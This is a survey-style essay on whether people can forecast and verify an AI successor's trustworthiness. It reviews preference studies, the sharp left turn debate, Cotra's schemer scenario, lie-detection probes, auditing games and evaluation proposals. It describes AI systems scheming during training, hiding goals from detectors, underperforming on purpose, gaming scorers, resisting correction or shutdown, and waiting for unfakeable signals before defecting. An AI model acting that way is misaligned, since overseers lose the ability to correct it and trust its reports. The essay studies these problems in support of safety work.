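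Translating the directions also requires already having the larger model. A result from Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns how values relate to one another rather than the direction of each one. If two values had similar vectors in one of their models, they usually had similar vectors in the others. The average correlation between models was 0.84. Someone who had studied only the smaller models could therefore have made a decent guess at which values would have similar vectors in a 32-billion-weight model before anyone trained it. The largest model was less than five times the size of the smallest, so this is a short extrapolation.

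### Preferences that become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied how preferences change with scale in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then tried to give every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ would be

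$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's answers were arbitrary, no set of values would predict them well.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time. Probes could also predict the values from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

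Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If the trend continued, today's best models would be a reasonable guide to the preferences of the next ones, though a small model would be a poor guide because many of its preferences hadn't settled yet. But the trend might not continue once AIs learn mainly from their own experience instead of from the same human writing.

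It isn't clear that these preferences are goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models in the same way and correctly predicted 94% of the choices they hadn't used to fit the values. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better when they preferred the outcome being funded.

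The models didn't write better texts when offered prizes they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the prizes chose the text with the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect extra effort. Harmful prizes made the texts worse, so the models weren't ignoring the prizes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that a model will work to bring those outcomes about. A forecaster who treated the choices as goals might therefore be predicting which outcomes the successor would say it prefers rather than which it would work toward.

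### Goals that survive reflection

Even if the fledgling has goals, and they survive further training and a move to a larger model, it might change them itself. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent would keep it after examining it and gaining the power to change it. Byrnes's argument about honesty applies to most goals. An agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now, so it will usually reject the change.

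Mazeika and colleagues found something like this in language models' stated preferences. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, particularly when the existing preference was strong. This is reassuring if the preferences are good, but a reason to expect resistance to correction if they are bad. The researchers stress that their results don't show current models actively resisting.

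The argument is weaker for an agent with several drives that pull in different directions. People who take drugs to reduce their appetite or improve their attention are acting on some of their desires to suppress others. The fledgling in *Deep Deceptiveness* did much the same when it came to see its aversion to deception as a malfunction. A forecaster would therefore need to know both which drives an AI had and which it would favor when they conflicted.

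Even an agent determined to keep its goal may find that the goal no longer has a clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and when the agent adopts a better model, the things its goal refers to may not appear in it. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and has to decide what its goal now requires.

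De Blanc works through a much simpler case, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for the best match between the old and new models, so that the agent can use either one to simulate the other. His program matches the ends with the ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place is about equally like the old second and third.

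Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the probability that new place $j$ corresponds to old place $i$. The value of each new place is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

The right-hand end gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, so this goal carries over to the new corridor. But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third place. In the old corridor, that place was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the new corridor those are two different places.

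| Goal in the old corridor | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's method would send the agent to place 4. A programmer who meant "third from the left" would have wanted it to go elsewhere. The agent's behavior in the old corridor could not have revealed the difference, and a perfect reading of its goal could not have either, because the goal contained only one place. To predict where the agent would go, researchers would have to know how it translates old goals into new models. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is practical only for very small models.

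Goals that matter to people could split in the same way. A fledgling might learn to obey its operators when every operator is a human typing instructions. Its successor might deal with AIs that act on people's behalf, or with people whose opinions it could easily change, and it would have to decide whether obeying them still counted as obeying its operators. Researchers could search for these ambiguities by inventing unfamiliar cases and observing how the fledgling's concepts respond, but they would find only the ambiguities they thought to test.

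### The sharp left turn

Soares thinks that changes like these will tend to arrive together, and that an AI's abilities will hold up much better through them than its goals. He argues for this sharp left turn most fully in *A central AI alignment problem*. As in his exchange with Karnofsky, his reason is that many kinds of training push an AI towards good methods, which work almost anywhere, but nothing pushes its goal as strongly towards the one its developers want. An AI that plans well also has reasons to get around restrictions, such as being shut down.

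His main example is human evolution, and like Park, he points to contraception. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex rather than for descendants, and they kept that desire when they became able to reason about reproduction. Their abilities carried over much better. People reached the Moon with the same brains that had evolved on the savannah, without any further selection for building rockets.

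Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI to let certain characters in video games switch it off. The company has also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the turn, the lesson about wishful thinking still holds, because wishful thinking is a handicap everywhere, but the lesson about being switched off fails. The turn doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their brains.

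Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is a poor guide to how an AI would grow. He argues that humans advanced suddenly because they became able to pass on far more of what they learned than other animals could. Language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so he thinks they have no comparable jump ahead of them. He also argues that an AI can teach itself only where it can judge its own work better than it can produce it, and that the need to gather new evidence would limit how fast it learns.

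Beren Millidge argues for the opposite of Soares's conclusion, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a super-plague but firmly oppose anyone making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to plans far beyond any its teachers could have devised. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute the evolutionary example itself. They point out that humans are still numerous and mostly still want children, so natural selection arguably didn't do so badly.

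A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the analogy between evolution and AI training can't settle much either way. Any successful plan for aligning AI will depend on some difference between the two, so people have to examine the differences one by one. For example, developers can inspect an AI and correct it while it learns, which natural selection couldn't do with humans.

Byrnes tried to reconcile the two sides in early 2025. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy, and instead imagines a designer who wanted people to have many descendants. She built human brains 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, birth control and people who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Their brains are the same, but people kept producing new ideas, selecting the ones that made sense and building on them, until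 they lived in a world where their old drives led to new behaviour.

On this account, the two sides disagree largely because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people stay involved each time an AI discovers something, they can tell it how their wishes apply to the discovery, and Millidge's argument is strong. If the AI makes thousands of discoveries alone, its concepts and options may change so much that its original training no longer determines what it will do. Byrnes expects people to build AIs that work alone, and is mostly pessimistic.

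Byrnes thought that AIs at the time couldn't yet build up much knowledge in this way without human help. AIs have improved a lot since. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had been trying to solve since 1991. This shows that AIs can go well beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. Byrnes worries more about subjects like military strategy or running a business, where an AI would have to rely on its own judgment of which ideas make sense.

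### What would count as evidence

Soares said in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him about what it will do after the turn, because he expects AIs to get better at answering them as they get better at everything else. A real technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a turn, but he couldn't say which levels and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He admits that sceptics may get no convincing evidence until it is too late. He may be right, but this also makes his hypothesis hard to test.

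His view would gain support if AIs became highly capable in fields far from their training while restraints that had worked until then failed in those fields, especially if this happened more in stronger AIs. Emergent misalignment is only weak support because, although it shows that good behaviour can fail on many subjects at once, the cause was bad training examples rather than a gain in ability. Evidence against his view would be AIs that worked for long periods in new fields and kept restraints their developers had tested only in old ones.

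Pope's view would look stronger if AIs improved roughly in line with the new data and experiments they had to learn from, and weaker if one improved sharply with little of either. Millidge's view would look weaker if an AI clearly understood that people would object to a plan and carried it out anyway. Byrnes's view could be tested most directly, by letting copies of one AI learn for months while people corrected some of them at each discovery and left the others alone. He would expect the values of the unsupervised copies to drift further, and if they didn't, supervision would matter less than he thinks.

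No experiment has yet followed an AI from when people could study and correct it to when it far surpassed them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed one model through almost all of its training, but it was small and never came close to superintelligence. Mazeika and colleagues covered a much wider range of ability by comparing different models, so they did not track one system's preferences as it grew.

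## What one would have to know to tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one

People who can't observe a fledgling AI's development could still decide whether to let it continue. To decide well, they would have to distinguish an AI that behaves well because it wants what they want from one that behaves well for some other reason. In a guest essay on Karnofsky's blog, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who worked at Open Philanthropy, compared this problem to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references to check and no trusted adult to ask. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child now or satisfy the letter of the instructions, whatever happens later. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

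The child can ask for plans or set a trial period, but a sycophant can offer a bad plan that sounds good, and a schemer can do excellent work until the job is secure. Developers who judge an AI only by its outputs have the same problem, because all three types can score well in training.

Cotra's schemer is an AI that designs drugs. Early in training, understanding physics and chemistry nearly always helps it, so it develops a drive to understand them. Later it learns enough to realise that it is in training and that its developers would remove this drive if they noticed it. It hopes to run huge particle-collider experiments one day, so it designs drugs exactly as a saint would until nobody can correct it.

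Cotra allows that training may not produce schemers. Optimists think an honest model may be the easiest kind for training to find, and pessimists think the opposite. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she worried that developers would sometimes reward dishonesty by accident, for example when an AI gets better results by secretly charging some of its computing costs to another team. Like Byrnes, she thought punishing this might only teach the AI to be more careful.

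All three types have to understand what people want and what people will approve of, so finding these concepts inside an AI wouldn't show which type it is. Even an AI that often thinks about deception could be a saint trying to avoid it. The types differ in which considerations determine their actions. Suppose researchers could make an AI believe that nobody would discover a mistake it had made. A saint would still correct the mistake, but a sycophant would have no reason to. If they made the AI believe that nobody could control it any more, a sycophant would go on seeking approval, while a schemer would turn to its own plans.

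Testers try to create such beliefs with invented scenarios, but a capable AI may recognize that they are invented. Interpretability might let researchers change the belief directly, as Lindsey's team tried to do when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested. Even so, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't know what set of tests would convince her that a model had a deeply rooted motivation not to escape human control.

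### Finding a problem and finding none

One clear discovery can be enough evidence that an AI has a problem. Evidence that it has none must cover everything in the AI that could matter, which is why Nanda considers it so hard to prove a negative.

One proposal for assuring that a model is safe, called enumerative safety, is to list all of its features and check that none relates to dangerous abilities or intentions. The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that this was doomed from the start. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. The abilities people worry about also consist of ordinary parts. To understand its own situation, for example, a model has to know things like the date, where it is and what its users need, and removing that knowledge would make it less useful.

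Segerie also quotes an argument by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that a scheming AI may have no plan for researchers to find. Just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle, an AI that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. It may only have learned that pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain influence while they are watching. Researchers could then list every thought it had ever had without finding a plan to seize power.

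Several people replied to Segerie. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, defended basic research whose uses nobody can foresee, as critics of Nanda's pragmatic approach did later. A commenter pointed out that "gene" and "species" are vague concepts too, but biologists have learned a lot with them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wanted interpretability to improve other safety methods. For example, when two AIs debate a question in front of a judge, each could point out what the other was thinking about as well as what it had written.

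*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* disputes the claim that a clever enough AI could always hide its deception. Some deception may be impossible to decode, but people can build methods that catch deception in some learning programs. In practice, it matters whether undecodable deception or the methods for catching deception arrive first, and how much effort the checking takes. Programmers already prove that some complicated software, including versions of the Linux kernel, meets its specification.

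These are good reasons to do interpretability research, but none of them shows that a list of features would be enough to declare a model safe. Segerie later became more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's team has since made a lower priority.

Another commenter suggested that a complete account would require researchers to be able to explain any randomly chosen part of a model very well. A model rebuilt from their explanations should also perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original's compute. The commenter estimated that for a model with a trillion weights, the explanations would fill at least 200,000 pages. Nobody could read all of that, so people would have to rely on AIs to check most of it.

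People may not need to understand a system completely to tell whether it is trustworthy, if they can learn a few specific things about it. In increasing order of difficulty, they might learn whether it is lying, why it did something, what its aims are, what it would do if those aims conflicted with its instructions, and how its aims would change as it became more capable.

### Whether it is lying

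Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something broader than lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support claims like "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. An unreliable detector can still raise useful alarms, as Nanda argues, but a detector can assure us that a system is trustworthy only if something like the strong hope comes true.

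Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One model treated its user as a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on these 13 models, where guessing would score 0.5. They had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on similar models that were simply told to lie.

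An AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They had little choice, because people can't know that a model is lying without knowing what it believes, and finding that out is a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that somebody can already expose in another way.

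Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with probes trained on a far larger set of 163,016 conversations. The probes targeted only statements that a model believes to be false. In the most striking test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. Nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by the words alone, but the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

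One study tested a probe of models' internals on eight models with hidden goals. On five of them, the probe had a 90% to 99.7% chance of scoring a lie above an honest denial. But across all eight, it worked about as well to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". So most of what the probe detected was also available without examining the models' internals.

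One of the eight shows how a probe can detect lies well in one setting and give false assurance in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards an invented company called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of a free version. When it denied the goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When it told free users the same lie, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than it would flag among honest answers. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not believe it has the goal. Testers who examined only the free version would find nothing, while business customers would still get biased advice. Similarly, a fledgling AI might have a character that no test has brought out.

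Other studies raise doubts about what probes detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions still worked when the model's reply stated nothing true or false, so they were apparently detecting the instruction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on familiar data and worse than guessing on other data.

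### How much a pass is worth

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a fledgling AI is untrustworthy. They have a test that catches 90% of untrustworthy systems and wrongly flags 5% of trustworthy ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be untrustworthy, and 20 of those would pass. So would 760 of the 800 trustworthy ones. If the AI passes, the chance that it is untrustworthy is therefore

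$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{20}{780} \approx 2.6\%$$

Now suppose they use the same test on a successor, again starting from a 20% chance that it is untrustworthy, but the test catches only 30% of untrustworthy successors. Then 140 of the 200 untrustworthy successors would pass, and the chance that a successor that passed is untrustworthy would be 140 in 900, or about 16%.

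The table repeats the calculation for some measured detection rates. These rates are for lies or episodes of bad behaviour rather than whole systems, so they only illustrate the calculation. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents. The probe had a 97.9% chance of ranking a bad episode above a good one, but it missed many bad episodes when the researchers set it to give few false alarms.

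| Test | Catches | Wrongly flags | Chance untrustworthy after an alarm | Chance untrustworthy after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, fledgling | 90% | 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| Example, successor | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser setting | 56.8% | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter setting | 18.9% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Bird Labs model, business customers | 94% | 2% | 92% | 1.5% |
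| Bird Labs model, free users | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |

A weakened test can still give useful alarms. In the successor example, an alarm raises the chance that the system is untrustworthy from 20% to 60%, but a pass lowers it only to 16%. With the Bird Labs model's free users, neither an alarm nor a pass is useful evidence.

The overall detection rate can also hide large differences between types of untrustworthy system. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance that the AI is a sycophant and a 5% chance that it is a schemer, and the test catches 99% of sycophants but only 63% of schemers. It still catches 90% of untrustworthy systems overall. After a pass, the chance that the AI is a sycophant falls from 15% to about 0.2%, but the chance that it is a schemer falls only from 5% to about 2.4%, so schemers account for nearly all the remaining risk.

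In practice, nobody would know whether the detection rate for a successor was 90% or 30%, because people could measure it only on weaker models with planted faults. Training a system on a detector's outputs can also make the detector less reliable.

### Why it did what it did

To predict when a system that has lied will lie again, people need to know what caused the lie, not only that it happened. A feature may not be the cause even if its name suggests it is.

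DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had language models play a game of hidden identities in which lying was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once. In the model whose features the researchers examined, most of the features with labels like "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during the lies, though one for secrecy responded. In another model, Llama 3.3 70B, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning more than 100 deception-related features down or up did not stop it from lying.

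A feature's label may describe the text that activates it, and a model telling a lie isn't necessarily writing about lying. The study is also small, with 2 to 30 games per model. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all the features at once. The comparison separated cases where a model made an illegal share trade from cases where it refused. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and the format of trading data, so they may have indicated trading rather than dishonesty.

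The Alignment Research Center has worked on a harder version of the problem, in which people can't check the facts themselves. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the plan that Soares later reviewed, describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the people don't notice the theft, though the AI may know about it.

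The second system in this plan, called the reporter, would tell people whether the diamond is still there. It might learn to translate the AI's internal information about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what people would conclude from the video. Like a saint and a sycophant, the two methods give the same answers whenever people can check, so ordinary training can't ensure that the reporter learns to translate.

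The centre later looked for a way round this by explaining behaviour. Researchers would work out why the camera normally shows a diamond, and a good explanation would depend on the diamond being there. If the camera later showed a diamond for some other reason, they would treat that as an alarm, even without knowing what the reason was. They could do this without finding a "deception" feature or even defining deception, but they would need an explanation that covered all the normal cases and excluded the abnormal ones, which is far more than researchers can now produce for a large model's behaviour.

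### What it is aiming at

Auditing games test whether people can discover a system's aims by having them search a model for a planted aim or habit. In the 2025 Anthropic game that Amodei cited, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only question the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

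People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. The investigator had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

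It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the models. A helper AI wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text.

Interpretability tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models in which researchers had planted the behaviour using documents that described it, and which had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. One tool added a direction to the models' activations to make them more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

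The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-competition problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable model might have followed up on the hint.

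*AuditBench* is good for comparing tools, but it provides little evidence about whether they can establish that a model is trustworthy. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless one. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that behaviours planted by a short, narrow round of training may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually. Many of the behaviours are habits rather than aims. Discovering that a model flatters its users doesn't show whether it wants their approval or has just learned to write that way.

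### What it would do if its aims and instructions conflicted

Hubinger doubts that behavioural tests will ever be enough to show that an AI's aims are good, though he thinks they can measure its abilities. If developers train a model on a task, the training pushes the model to reveal how well it can do the task. Nothing similar exposes a schemer, because it already gives the answers its developers want. He discusses this difference further in *When can we trust model evaluations?*.

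*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) proposes evaluating the developers as well as the model. Before making a model more capable, the developers would have to show that they understood what kind of model they had and why their training had produced it. They would have to understand more as the model's abilities grew, and could use interpretability or any other method that worked.

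Hubinger hasn't found a satisfactory way to test this understanding. Auditing games measure how well a tool works across many models, but not how well anyone understands a particular one. Developers could instead predict how their model will behave in new situations, but they might do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either model. Hubinger also sees no clear reason why developers who succeed at ordinary predictions should succeed at the most important one, which is whether the AI will turn against people when it can. A scheming AI might wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that only a much more powerful computer could solve.

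A third method, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by altering the parts of the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Hubinger objects that developers could pass the test by claiming that every part matters to every behaviour. A researcher at Redwood Research, the lab that developed the method, replied that the lab was experimenting with penalties for large explanations and was letting an adversary look for important parts that an explanation had left out.

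The adversary partly addresses another of Hubinger's requirements, that explanations hold in the worst case and not just on average. He also suggests a test in which developers correct a fault only by removing training examples. They could do this reliably only if they knew what the model had learned from each example. Retraining a large model for every test would cost too much, so someone would have to find a cheaper approximation. Alternatively, developers could be required to explain every past failure before continuing. This would be easier, but it would work only if the early failures weren't catastrophic.

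*Giving AIs safe motivations* is more optimistic about studying behaviour, especially if AIs do much of the work. The *AuditBench* results give this view some support, since the best tools there did not examine the models' internals. But the models in *AuditBench* showed their hidden behaviours in situations an investigator could create, and a scheming AI might not.

### How its aims would change as it grew

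Hubinger asks developers to explain why they got the model they did. This is more useful for a forecast than knowing only what the model is like now, because developers who knew how training had produced an AI's aims would have some basis for predicting how further training would affect those aims. They would also need to know whether the aims were reflectively stable.

Cotra's drug-designing AI shows why even this might not be enough. Researchers who read its aims perfectly early in training would have found a drive to understand physics and chemistry, and no wish to deceive anyone. That drive never changed, but the AI began scheming when it learned that it was in training and that its developers might remove the drive. To predict this, the researchers would have had to ask what an AI with that much curiosity would do once it understood its situation, and whether it cared enough about anything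 else to keep it from scheming.
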